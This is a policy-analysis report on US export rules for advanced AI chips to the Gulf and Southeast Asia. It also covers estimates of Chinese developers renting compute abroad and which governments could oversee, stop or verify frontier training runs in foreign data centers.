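Investment in the United States is part of the bargain, although the July rule doesn't make it a formal condition of approval. BIS justified the UAE's better treatment partly by citing more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and Al Otaiba says the UAE has committed $1.4 trillion over the next decade. MGX, an Emirati state investment fund, helped finance OpenAI's original Stargate project in the United States. BIS promises to look favorably on MGX's license applications but didn't add it to the list of approved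 companies, as Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* points out. Aleria also plans to place up to 16,000 Blackwell chips in the United States, and Humain is developing data centers there with an American partner.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia under the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but does not mention the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Holland & Knight's account, which seems at first to contradict the rule's text, adds the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

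The July rule helps explain the difference. At the time, the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement for the most powerful chips applied worldwide, but BIS enforced it only for certain groups of countries. When BIS moved the UAE out of those groups in July, it said it would keep enforcing the requirement there, except for the companies and agencies on its list. In November it abolished the worldwide requirement, which would have ended the requirement for the UAE too without a provision specifically for that country. What Holland & Knight describes as a new requirement therefore looks like the July arrangement in a new legal form.

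The rules for American companies still differ by country. In Malaysia and the other four countries, any company headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exception if the exporter files reports. In the UAE, an American company can qualify only if BIS has listed it. Anthropic was not on the July list, for example, so a shipment of advanced chips to an Anthropic site there would need a license unless BIS added the company.

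Saudi Arabia isn't among the five countries because older rules already cover it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the November rule restores the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia belongs to D:4, the group for missile-technology concerns, which the UAE left in July. Humain therefore still needs licenses for its advanced chips, and the UAE's list of approved companies doesn't help it.

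### Whether the deals bind the Gulf to the United States

Supporters argue that supplying chips to the Gulf states secures their loyalty. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," Al Otaiba said of the UAE's commitment to American technology. BIS made a similar case in July, describing the UAE as a close military partner and a regional leader in export controls. If American companies also run the largest sites, they bring their own security practices and have staff there.

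This argument is strongest if the Gulf states could otherwise turn to China. In 2025 Huawei had a small share of worldwide sales, which made China a weak alternative at the scale they want, so Washington may have been able to ask for more than it got. But Chinese production could grow, and switching later would be expensive for a country that has built its data centers around Nvidia's chips and software.

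When the first deals emerged, Silicon UK reported that opponents in Washington worried Chinese companies could obtain the chips physically or rent them through the cloud. The November rule addresses part of the cloud rental risk. It does less about the objection that the host governments themselves could change course. If one fell out with Washington, OpenAI and Oracle could cut off software and withdraw their engineers, but the buildings, the power supply and perhaps 100,000 working chips would remain on its territory.

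The United States has the most influence while the Gulf states are still waiting for deliveries. BIS can let G42's approval lapse in April or refuse Humain's next license. Existing chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the Emirati and Saudi governments have a reason to cooperate for as long as they want the newest hardware. US influence would be less useful in a sudden crisis, because a cluster can finish a serious training run within months, long before its chips are obsolete.

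Saudi Arabia's stated aim of depending less on other countries should also make supporters a little uneasy. When Humain's AMD system went live, the companies promoted the American hardware as a contribution to Saudi "AI sovereignty", which The National explains as running digital infrastructure with less reliance on other nations.

### Attacks on Gulf data centers

In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE. Amazon said drones hit both sites directly, causing structural damage and disrupting power, according to Khaleej Times. El Colombiano reports that drones also hit an Amazon site in Bahrain. Khazna says all its existing data centers kept running and that the fighting caused no delivery delays at the new campus, partly because the company had already moved equipment there.

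In April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a target, a more specific threat than the general danger of a war zone. Iran and the United States signed a 14-point deal in June, but hostilities have escalated since. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, warned that data centers and AI facilities across the region could become targets if the conflict resumed.

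Saudi Arabia is also exposed to attack. On October 10 an attack by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, killed at least 13 people at Riyadh's international airport and injured more than 300. The kingdom then postponed the investment conference where Humain's chief executive was due to speak. The attack didn't target a data center, but Humain has to persuade foreign tenants to put billions of dollars of equipment in the same country.

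According to The National, Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking the 5-gigawatt campus into a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities, air defenses, and duplicate power and cooling. Splitting the campus would limit the damage from any one strike but raise costs, because every site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling.

Spreading computing capacity across several sites can also slow a large training run. It affects inference much less, because separate sites can serve separate users. If the UAE spreads out its capacity, the later phases may suit inference better than the largest training runs. The 1-gigawatt first phase would remain the best place to train and the most valuable target.

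## Estimating how much training capacity sits abroad

The latest estimates suggest that in 2026 Chinese developers were renting somewhat more than 1 million H100-equivalents outside China, about a fifth of all the computing power they could use. Nobody has measured this directly, and data center operators rarely name their tenants. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, none would say. Analysts have to infer the number from chip sales, the use of Chinese AI products, satellite images of buildings and the few tenants whose names are public.

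### Adding up the chips

The simplest approach is to list every way a Chinese company can get chips and add up the quantities. ChinaTalk did this in April 2026 and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure lay between 1.8 and 4.8 million. It attributed about 460,000 to legal purchases from foreign companies, 904,000 to Chinese chipmakers, 1,026,000 to renting abroad, and 452,000 to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

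The figure for legal purchases is fairly reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. ChinaTalk had no comparable data for rentals, so it gave each known project a range of plausible sizes. The widest range was for a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. Ranges were narrower where the press had reported a number of chips, as with INF Tech in Indonesia. For data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk drew ranges from tender documents and other reports. It then added a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer program repeatedly picked a random value from each range and calculated the total. The middle result was about 1.03 million, and most results fell between 600,000 and 1.8 million.

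A simulation like this shows how separate uncertainties combine, but it can't correct a bad guess. If the multiplier for undiscovered rentals is too low, the whole range is too low. ChinaTalk had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing small cloud companies for capacity but didn't know how many had succeeded. The total could also be too high, because ChinaTalk didn't subtract chips that have burned out.

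The part of the total inside China, about 1.8 million, can be roughly checked against a Chinese government speech that a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 runs at roughly one petaflop on 16-bit numbers, so the two figures are reasonably close if the official was using that format. The speech can't be used to check the estimate for rentals.

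The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a similar count in October 2026. According to ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, IFP estimated China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million accessible remotely through foreign clouds. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million accessible remotely. The rented share would rise from just over a fifth to almost a third, and renting would supply more than 40% of the growth. IFP also expected US-designed chips to provide about 65% of the computing power in 2027. The forecast predates the November rule, so the 2.8 million is better read as what Chinese companies might have rented without the rule.

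### Why ChinaTalk's estimate moved

In April, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented more than a third of China's computing power abroad. In November, using a new model, it estimated roughly a fifth. The estimated share fell even though the estimate of rented capacity rose from 1.03 million to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the later number covers only capacity suited to training the most advanced models.

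The share fell because the estimated total grew much faster. If 1.2 million is a fifth, China has about 6 million H100-equivalents, more than double the April figure. If ChinaTalk also counts smaller rentals in that fifth, the total is even higher. Some of the increase is presumably real, since companies kept installing chips. But IFP expects the Chinese total to take more than a year to double, and ChinaTalk's two estimates are only seven months apart, so much of the change probably comes from the new model rather than new chips.

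| Estimate | Published | All Chinese compute (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.03 million | 36% |
| IFP, for 2026 | October 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million | 22% |
| IFP, for the end of 2027 | October 2026 | 8.8 million | 2.8 million | 32% |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |

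ChinaTalk's November article also says rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use to train frontier models. The share is a third rather than a fifth because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk sets the minimum cluster size at 2,000 chips in its model of the rule's effects. That minimum is generous, since 2,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about 20 years to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's.

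Adding up H100-equivalents may also make Chinese-made chips look far more useful for training than they are. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 of an H100, five times as much as Nvidia's H20, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes the 910C as slightly worse than the H20 for training. If the 910C is in fact worse, both shares understate how much rented chips matter.

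The delay in sending data between China and data centers abroad shouldn't matter much for large training runs, because the heavy traffic is between chips inside the site. Because of that delay, ChinaTalk doubted in April that Chinese developers could use rented chips for such runs. The November article counts the same kind of clusters as frontier capacity, which makes more sense.

### Working back from demand

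ChinaTalk's other April estimate came from a colleague who ignored chip sales and estimated how much computing power China's AI industry would need. He started with inference, calculating that chatbots, business customers, recommendation feeds, video generators and surveillance systems would together keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Because chips in service are busy only part of the time, ChinaTalk divided that figure by 55% and got about 431,000.

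For training, ChinaTalk estimated how many runs Chinese developers carry out in a year, using DeepSeek's disclosed figure, raised by half, as a yardstick. Including failed experiments and research, the total came to 298 million chip-hours. It assumed that a training chip works four months a year at 80% utilization, or about 2,336 hours. Dividing the total by the hours per chip gives 128,000 chips.

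Training and inference together therefore need about 558,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any given moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between runs or held in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents acquired.

This matches the supply count almost exactly, and the two analysts compared notes only after finishing. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last step multiplies the earlier result by five, based on a 20% figure drawn from conversations and commonly proposed values. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The demand estimate also covers Chinese workloads wherever the chips are, so it can't be used to tell where those chips are. Subtracting the chips inside China would give a figure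 for rented chips, but that figure would contain the errors of both estimates.

License applications are a more direct sign of what Chinese companies want. According to ChinaTalk's November article, a House disclosure on November 19 revealed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. That is nearly as much computing power as all the rented capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate. BIS returned the applications without action. Companies may ask for more than they expect to get, so the applications are evidence of demand and don't belong in a count of existing chips.

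### Estimating chips from satellite images

According to its methodology, Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news, other databases and social media, then studies satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It uses a building's cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and so how much power the computers inside can draw. It then estimates the number of chips from the power.

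Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the largest site in Johor had 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 megawatts of power for computers as of October 2, 2026. At the end of 2024, the site had two working buildings and about 34,000 H100-equivalents. By late January 2026, four more buildings looked complete, which raised the estimate to 282,000. The last four still had construction work at the edges in April. Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity, so it counted them as operational in October. More than half of the current estimate therefore depends on this assumed timetable.

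The type of chip matters as much as the timetable. Epoch AI believes Nusajaya uses Nvidia H100s and B300s, and its figures work out to more than 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents for 170 megawatts at a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips, which is fewer than 500 per megawatt. A wrong guess about the chips could throw an estimate off by a factor of two or more, even if the power figure is right. Epoch AI may also undercount Nusajaya's capacity, because it leaves out three older buildings that it doesn't think were built for large-scale AI.

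ChinaTalk analyzed Epoch AI's data on sites abroad whose tenants are probably Chinese and found that about 94% of the computing power is at three sites in Johor: DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas campuses and Bridge Data Centres' MY06. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. Together, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Nusajaya seems to account for most of that increase.

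Epoch AI lists the owner of Nusajaya's chips as unknown. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk believes this is ByteDance, which is a reasonable inference. Mingtiandi, an Asian property news site, reported that ByteDance was the anchor tenant of MY06's first phase. These facts don't establish who uses every AI chip on these campuses, and the other 31% of DayOne's revenue comes from other customers.

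The 94% figure also doesn't mean that nearly all Chinese rentals are in Johor, because Epoch AI looks for very large sites and can easily miss a few thousand chips in another company's data center in Jakarta or Osaka. Even in the United States, where permits and disclosures are plentiful, large sites hold only part of the country's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American data centers that together held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide at the time. The database has since grown to 99 sites, but analysts who rely on it will still undercount scattered rentals.

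### Sorting data centers by tenant

Garcia Herrero (2026), an economist at the French bank Natixis, estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32% of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. Natixis couldn't identify the tenants of another 31%, so the figure would be 63% if all of them were Chinese.

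Malaysia and Thailand each have more than 45% of their capacity linked to China, and Singapore has about 15%, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Bridge and DayOne hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Their connection to China comes mainly through their customers, and ByteDance is reportedly the largest tenant of each.

These percentages measure something different from what ChinaTalk estimated. Natixis measures data center capacity in general, which includes ordinary servers running an online shop as well as AI clusters. A site can also count as China-linked because of its ownership, so some of the 32% may serve customers from elsewhere. Multiplying a country's AI chips by 32% would therefore not give a sound estimate of Chinese training capacity there.

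The true figure could be higher than 63%, because a known tenant from outside China may be a cloud company that rents the chips to a Chinese developer, as Aolani does with ByteDance. An analyst who sees only Aolani's name on a lease would wrongly count that capacity as used by a non-Chinese company.

Natixis also says that about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. If that share holds for IFP's total of 1 million H100-equivalents, the whole region would have about 670,000. But the Johor and Batam sites added about that much in nine months, on top of their existing capacity. Either IFP's estimate is too low or already out of date, or a good part of the capacity at those sites is empty or serves non-Chinese customers, and there isn't enough public data to tell which.

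### A range from 670,000 to 9 million

In a May post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) tries to find the limits of what is possible and gives the widest published range, from about 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is the sum of Chinese rentals reported by journalists and companies.

To get the upper bound, King begins with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing chips reserved for leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million. Finally, King sorts through Nvidia's smaller customers, who are grouped together in the sales data, which leaves 9 million that anyone could rent.

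King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of this range, if the press reports are accurate. Chinese companies could reach the upper bound of 9 million only by renting every available chip in the world. The lower bound covers only reported deals, so it could be too low. The range is wide mostly because cloud companies disclose so little about their customers.

ChinaTalk, IFP and King all estimate about a million, but their estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk and King both use Epoch AI's chip sales figures and many of the same news stories about a few deals. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains that Epoch AI builds its sales data from financial reports and analysts' estimates. If the press has missed a large category of rentals, all of these estimates could be too low.

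### How this compares with the United States

All of this is modest by American standards. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's database, has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers rent in total for frontier work. ChinaTalk compares that rented total to what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. The five largest American sites together have about 4.9 million. Nusajaya is smaller than any of them, although it has seven times the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

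National comparisons are harder to interpret. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China had 15%. They sorted systems by location, so a cluster in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant didn't count toward China's share. ChinaTalk cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that overseas leasing by the big Chinese cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. It compares this with the 56 gigawatts of data center capacity expected in the United States by the end of 2026. The comparison is inexact because the two figures are for different years and not all of the 56 gigawatts will power AI chips.

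According to a widely repeated IFP figure, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China. ServerNews says this refers to computing power for training, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies it to AI computing power in general. The narrower version is more believable, because sixteen times IFP's Chinese total would be about 74 million H100-equivalents in the United States alone, and the whole world had bought only about 20 million by the end of 2025.

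### How much of it is for training

None of these methods separates training from inference. Epoch AI says only that the data centers it tracks may run experiments, train models or serve users. It adds that the buildings at one site may not share a network. If Nusajaya's ten buildings worked as a single cluster, they could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in under four weeks at 40% of peak speed. If they ran separately, they would be better suited to smaller runs or to inference.

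ChinaTalk estimates that China's AI industry needs 128,000 H100-equivalents for training and 431,000 for inference, so training accounts for a little under a quarter of demand. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. Applying those shares to the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents would give about 280,000 to 600,000 for training. This range is only illustrative, because ChinaTalk's share comes from assumptions about the whole Chinese industry and OpenAI's business is different from ByteDance's.

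The share abroad could be higher than either figure, because Chinese developers prefer Nvidia chips for training. It could also be lower, because ByteDance has a large international audience and may use some of its chips in Johor to recommend videos rather than train models. Epoch AI can start its estimates for OpenAI from the company's annual power figures, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but analysts have no such figures for the tenants in Johor.

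## Why the location of computing power matters for oversight

Location matters because a government with a legal right to oversee a training run also needs a way to enforce that right. The United States may claim authority over a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, because the chips are American, but only the Malaysian authorities can send inspectors into the building without another government's permission.

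*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two principles of international law that apply to foreign data centers. A state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. It may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Several governments can therefore claim authority over the same data center. Whether a claim succeeds depends on the government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

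### What gives a government authority over a run

A government may have grounds to act because the data center is on its territory, one of its companies operates the site, the chips contain its technology, the developer is one of its companies, or the developer sells the model in its market. The government's powers differ greatly depending on which of these grounds apply.

The country that hosts a data center has the most direct means of overseeing it. Subject to its own laws, it can send in inspectors, make operators keep records, cut off the electricity and seize the machines. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and small states have it as well as large ones. They suggest that a host could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before it allows training to begin. Norway already makes data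 center operators register with the government and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

An inspector in a data center can see the hardware, but to find out what the chips are computing, the inspector needs logs and account records, which the operator or tenant may keep in another country. The host country can stop a training run without understanding it, but it has no power over copies of the model that have already left the country.

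The home government of a foreign data center's operator can demand records, order the company to disconnect a customer, and fine the company if it refuses. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, law enforcement agencies can get warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues think China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. Noah Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the US government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Tan adds that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor their customers' workloads, though they technically can.

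How much an operator can reveal depends on its role. A cloud company controls the accounts and the machines. A company that provides only the building, power and cooling can turn off the electricity but may have no access to the tenant's servers. An operator's nationality doesn't give its home government a right to enter its sites, so American officials would need the host country's permission to inspect an American-run site abroad.

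The United States has most of the authority based on the chips, because American companies design most of them. It can attach conditions to export licenses, and since November 2026 its rules have imposed obligations on foreign companies that hold the chips after export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center may need a new license if it starts renting its existing chips to a restricted customer. This authority does not let officials enter a foreign site or switch off a chip, and most of the penalties work through trade. BIS can block future chip shipments, and The Vanguard USA adds that Washington could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List, its export blacklist.

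A developer's home government can order it to report a training run, stop it or hand over the model, and can punish the company and its managers if they refuse. It can do this wherever the training takes place, provided it knows about the run. A developer that wants to hide a run can rent computing power through a foreign subsidiary, and its home government then has to find the contract before it can act. Other governments need a different legal basis to act, because the developer is not based in their country.

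A government can also set conditions for selling a model in its market. The EU AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, even if they are based and train elsewhere. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The developer must notify the European Commission of such a model. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do not apply to a model that the developer keeps out of Europe.

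### Territory, ownership and chips

Governments that worry about relying on others for computing power often talk about "compute sovereignty". Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI Compute Sovereignty"), divide this into how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. These correspond roughly to the first three grounds above, although a data center's owner doesn't always operate it.

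ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a study of nine public cloud providers that represent about 70% of the world market. The study found that 33 countries had data centers with AI chips, and 24 of those had chips suitable for training. Only the United States, China and a few European countries also had domestic companies running the sites. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so even a European country with its own data centers and cloud companies usually depends on an American supplier.

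The census leaves out smaller cloud companies and private clusters, so it can't show who controls a site such as Aolani's in Malaysia. It also covers types of chips rather than quantities, so a country with a few suitable chips can appear among the 24 countries alongside one with 100,000.

The three layers help explain why attracting data centers doesn't necessarily make a country independent. Malaysia has plenty of computing power, but foreign companies operate much of it, and nearly all the advanced chips are American. The UAE has gone further by building up its own companies, G42 and Khazna, but it still needs US approval for chips. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the right layer to focus on depends on what a government wants to achieve. Territory matters most if it wants to stop a training run immediately, while a reliable chip supplier matters more if it wants to expand a cluster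 next year.

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far American authority extends through operators. They collected 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their value, which the researchers used as a rough substitute for computing power. Chinese companies operated 5% of the value. The researchers then combined this with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

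0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

On this estimate, the US government could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing power, either because it is in the United States or because an American company operates it. The figure is shaky because the researchers couldn't identify the operator for 36% of the investment, and their data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals and much of the construction in Johor. Some of the operators in the best-documented Chinese rentals, such as Aolani and Malaysia's YTL, aren't American. Authority over most of the world's computing power doesn't help the US government much if the training runs it worries about are in the remaining 24%.

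### Three training runs

The table applies the grounds to three hypothetical cases, all involving American chips. In the first, an American company operates a data center in the UAE, as OpenAI and Oracle are due to do at Stargate UAE. In the second, a Southeast Asian company rents chips to a Chinese developer. In the third, a Malaysian developer rents chips at a site in Malaysia from an American cloud company.

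| Training run | Who can inspect | Who can stop the run | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer in the UAE | The UAE can enter the site. The US can demand records from both companies but needs Emirati consent to enter. | The developer or operator, the US through either company, or the UAE at the site | The developer, and the operator if it monitors use or asks. US export rules don't require a report of the run. |
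| Chinese developer in Malaysia | Malaysia can enter the site. China can demand records from the developer. The US can make customer checks a condition of chip supply. | The developer or operator, China through the developer, or Malaysia at the site. The US can put pressure on the operator. | The developer, and the operator to some extent. BIS learns of the rental if someone applies for a license. |
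| Malaysian developer on a US cloud in Malaysia | Malaysia can enter the site and question the developer. The US can demand records from the cloud company. | The developer or cloud company, Malaysia at the site, or the US through the cloud company | The developer, and the cloud company to some extent. BIS may receive reports on the chips, which don't describe the run. |

The table shows which governments are in a position to act. Each would still need a domestic law authorizing the particular order, and a right to inspect a building doesn't automatically include a right to halt a training run.

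In the UAE case, both governments have strong powers, which is a problem only if they disagree. If Washington ordered the operator to shut down and Abu Dhabi ordered it to continue, the company would have to break one country's law. Its managers in the United States could try to disconnect the machines remotely, but its employees in Abu Dhabi would be subject to the local police, who could keep them from touching the equipment.

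The United States has the weakest position in the second case, although its new rule targets that case. Washington has no authority over the developer, and its only authority over the operator comes through the chips. It can threaten to cut off future deliveries, and an operator that wants to stay in business will probably comply. But an operator that already has all the chips it needs for a particular run could decide to finish the run before complying.

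Malaysia has more formal authority in the third case than any government has in the other two, because both the site and the developer are Malaysian. But it can't guarantee the developer access to the computing power. The American cloud company could close the developer's account if the US government ordered it to, and if Malaysia seized the building, it might not get the software and credentials needed to run it. Richardson and colleagues draw a similar lesson for governments that build data centers at home to gain digital sovereignty and then leave foreign companies to run them.

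The last column is the most worrying for oversight because many people may be able to stop a run, but few of them would hear about it in time. American companies that want to use the November rule's exception for Malaysia have to file monthly reports listing the parties, the type and number of chips, and their destination. These reports help BIS track the hardware, but they don't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer questions from the public.

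Malaysia may soon collect some information of its own. Its trade minister said in November that data centers will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. With both figures, officials could at least identify the sites large enough for a serious training run.

### Protecting weights and responding to incidents

The location of data centers would matter for safety even if the United States and China weren't rivals. A developer may want to keep criminals from obtaining a dangerous model, or a government may need to respond quickly when something goes wrong during training.

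During a training run, the model's weights are in the chips' memory, and the developer regularly saves copies to storage. A secret model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, small enough to fit on a portable drive. If someone stole the weights, a court could punish the thief, but nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

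Sastry and colleagues warn that data centers located abroad or foreign-owned can expose their users to espionage, sabotage and political interference. The host government can, for example, demand entry, recruit local staff or pass a law requiring access to the machines. A developer can encrypt its storage and limit what employees see, but its opponent still controls the building and the power supply.

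Egan therefore recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying less advanced computing power to other partners. She supports continuing to work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with security measures and safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States. When she wrote in July 2025, the United States and the UAE were still working out the security terms of their deal.

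Training AI in the United States solves only part of the security problem. A hacker on another continent can attack a data center in Texas as easily as one in Abu Dhabi, and a disloyal employee may work at either. A well-guarded site in the Gulf could be safer than a poorly guarded one in the United States. Egan's argument is strongest for threats from the host state, against which guards and good passwords offer limited protection.

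In an emergency, location matters little if the operator cooperates. Suppose a developer discovers that an intruder is copying its model's weights from a rented cluster abroad. An engineer can end the job and block the connection remotely, perhaps within minutes, without any government's permission.

A data center's location matters a great deal if an intruder has taken over the administrator accounts or the operator refuses to act, because someone then has to cut the network cables or the power on site. The host country's authorities can order this at once, while a foreign government has to persuade them. Investigators would also want the logs and disks, and shutting the machines down too hastily could destroy evidence in memory. US law could require an American operator to hand over its records. If the operator were local, American investigators would need help from the host government,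 which might be slow to act or embarrassed by what they might find.

Governments that host large clusters could agree in advance whom to call, who may order a shutdown and how to preserve evidence. Such an arrangement would be useful even between countries that disagree about export controls, because a host also has an interest in preventing a dangerous model from escaping from a data center on its territory.

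### Verifying an international limit

Location matters even more if governments agree to limit the size of training runs or slow them down. Each government would want to check that the others were complying, and a developer could move a forbidden run to a country outside the agreement.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs as large as Grok 4's, or about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4×10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Over nine months, the longest run that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense, that comes to about 9.5×10<sup>21</sup>. A developer would therefore need about 53,000 H100s:

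(5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) ÷ (9.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ≈ 53,000

A cluster of 53,000 H100s would draw about 66 megawatts before cooling, based on the earlier power estimate for 20,000 H100s. Relatively few countries have sites of this size, and those sites are hard to hide. The governments could start by inspecting every cluster with at least 53,000 H100-equivalents. They would also have to watch for smaller sites working together, because a developer could split a training run among them.

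Oversight gets harder over time if the aim is to keep developers from reaching a certain level of capability. If the computing power needed to reach that level halves every eight months, the rate Egan cites, a developer would need only an eighth of the original amount after two years, or about 6,600 H100s. INF Tech's reported rental of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia is already fairly close to that, since each chip does roughly the work of two H100s. A few governments could police a limit at first, but they might later need the cooperation of dozens unless they limited only the very largest training runs.

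The countries that matter for oversight can also change quickly. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large cloud providers and found three cloud regions in the UAE, none of which offered the Nvidia chips they were looking for. Malaysia had one region with such chips, but only V100s, which date from 2017. An agreement based on the main host countries of that year would probably have left out both countries. To work, an agreement would need a way to add new hosts before their clusters were finished, while their governments still needed chips and might accept inspections in return.

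Richardson and colleagues think data center operators could help with verification. Drawing on earlier work by Heim and others, they suggest that operators could keep records, check whether developers are keeping their commitments and enforce the rules. Operators suit this role because they are already on site and know how many chips each customer rents. American companies hold a share of the value of foreign data centers, so the US government could obtain some of this evidence through them.

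China would have little reason to believe an American operator's report that an American developer had stayed within the limit, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a report from Alibaba. Both would want inspectors they trusted, or equipment they had examined themselves, inside the data centers, which would require the host's consent. Technical checks that could show inspectors what the chips are doing without exposing a developer's secrets are also difficult.

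An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave large gaps in oversight. In the data Richardson and colleagues collected, projects with no identified American or Chinese operator made up 47% of the value outside the United States. They found more than $10 billion worth of such projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. The true share may be smaller, because some unidentified operators could be American or Chinese, but the two governments would still need help from other governments.

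If an agreement slowed AI training everywhere except in one country, developers would have a strong reason to rent computing power there, and that country could profit from staying out. The Nusajaya campus in Johor, for example, might finish a training run as large as Grok 4's within a month if its buildings worked as one cluster. A single country with a site like that could undermine the agreement, even if it had no important AI developers of its own.

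Third countries may also be useful for verification. Inspectors might get into a data center in Malaysia more easily than one run by a Chinese company in China, because Malaysia could admit them without asking Beijing. Tan suspects that Chinese developers prefer third countries to the United States partly because Washington can collect less intelligence there. If these developers moved their training back to China, outside governments would probably learn even less about it.

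### Whether the chips and the market make location irrelevant

This arguably gives too much weight to location. The United States can regulate American chips wherever they are, and the EU can regulate any developer that wants European customers. A company that depends on American chips and European customers can't escape oversight simply by renting computing power in another country.

The United States can influence data centers abroad without sending officials there, because operators depend on US-designed chips. Richardson and colleagues found such chips in every AI project for which they had chip information. Few large operators could do without their supplier, and host governments know it. On November 18, two days after BIS issued its rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country's data center operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply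 with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021 and presumably doesn't want to put it at risk.

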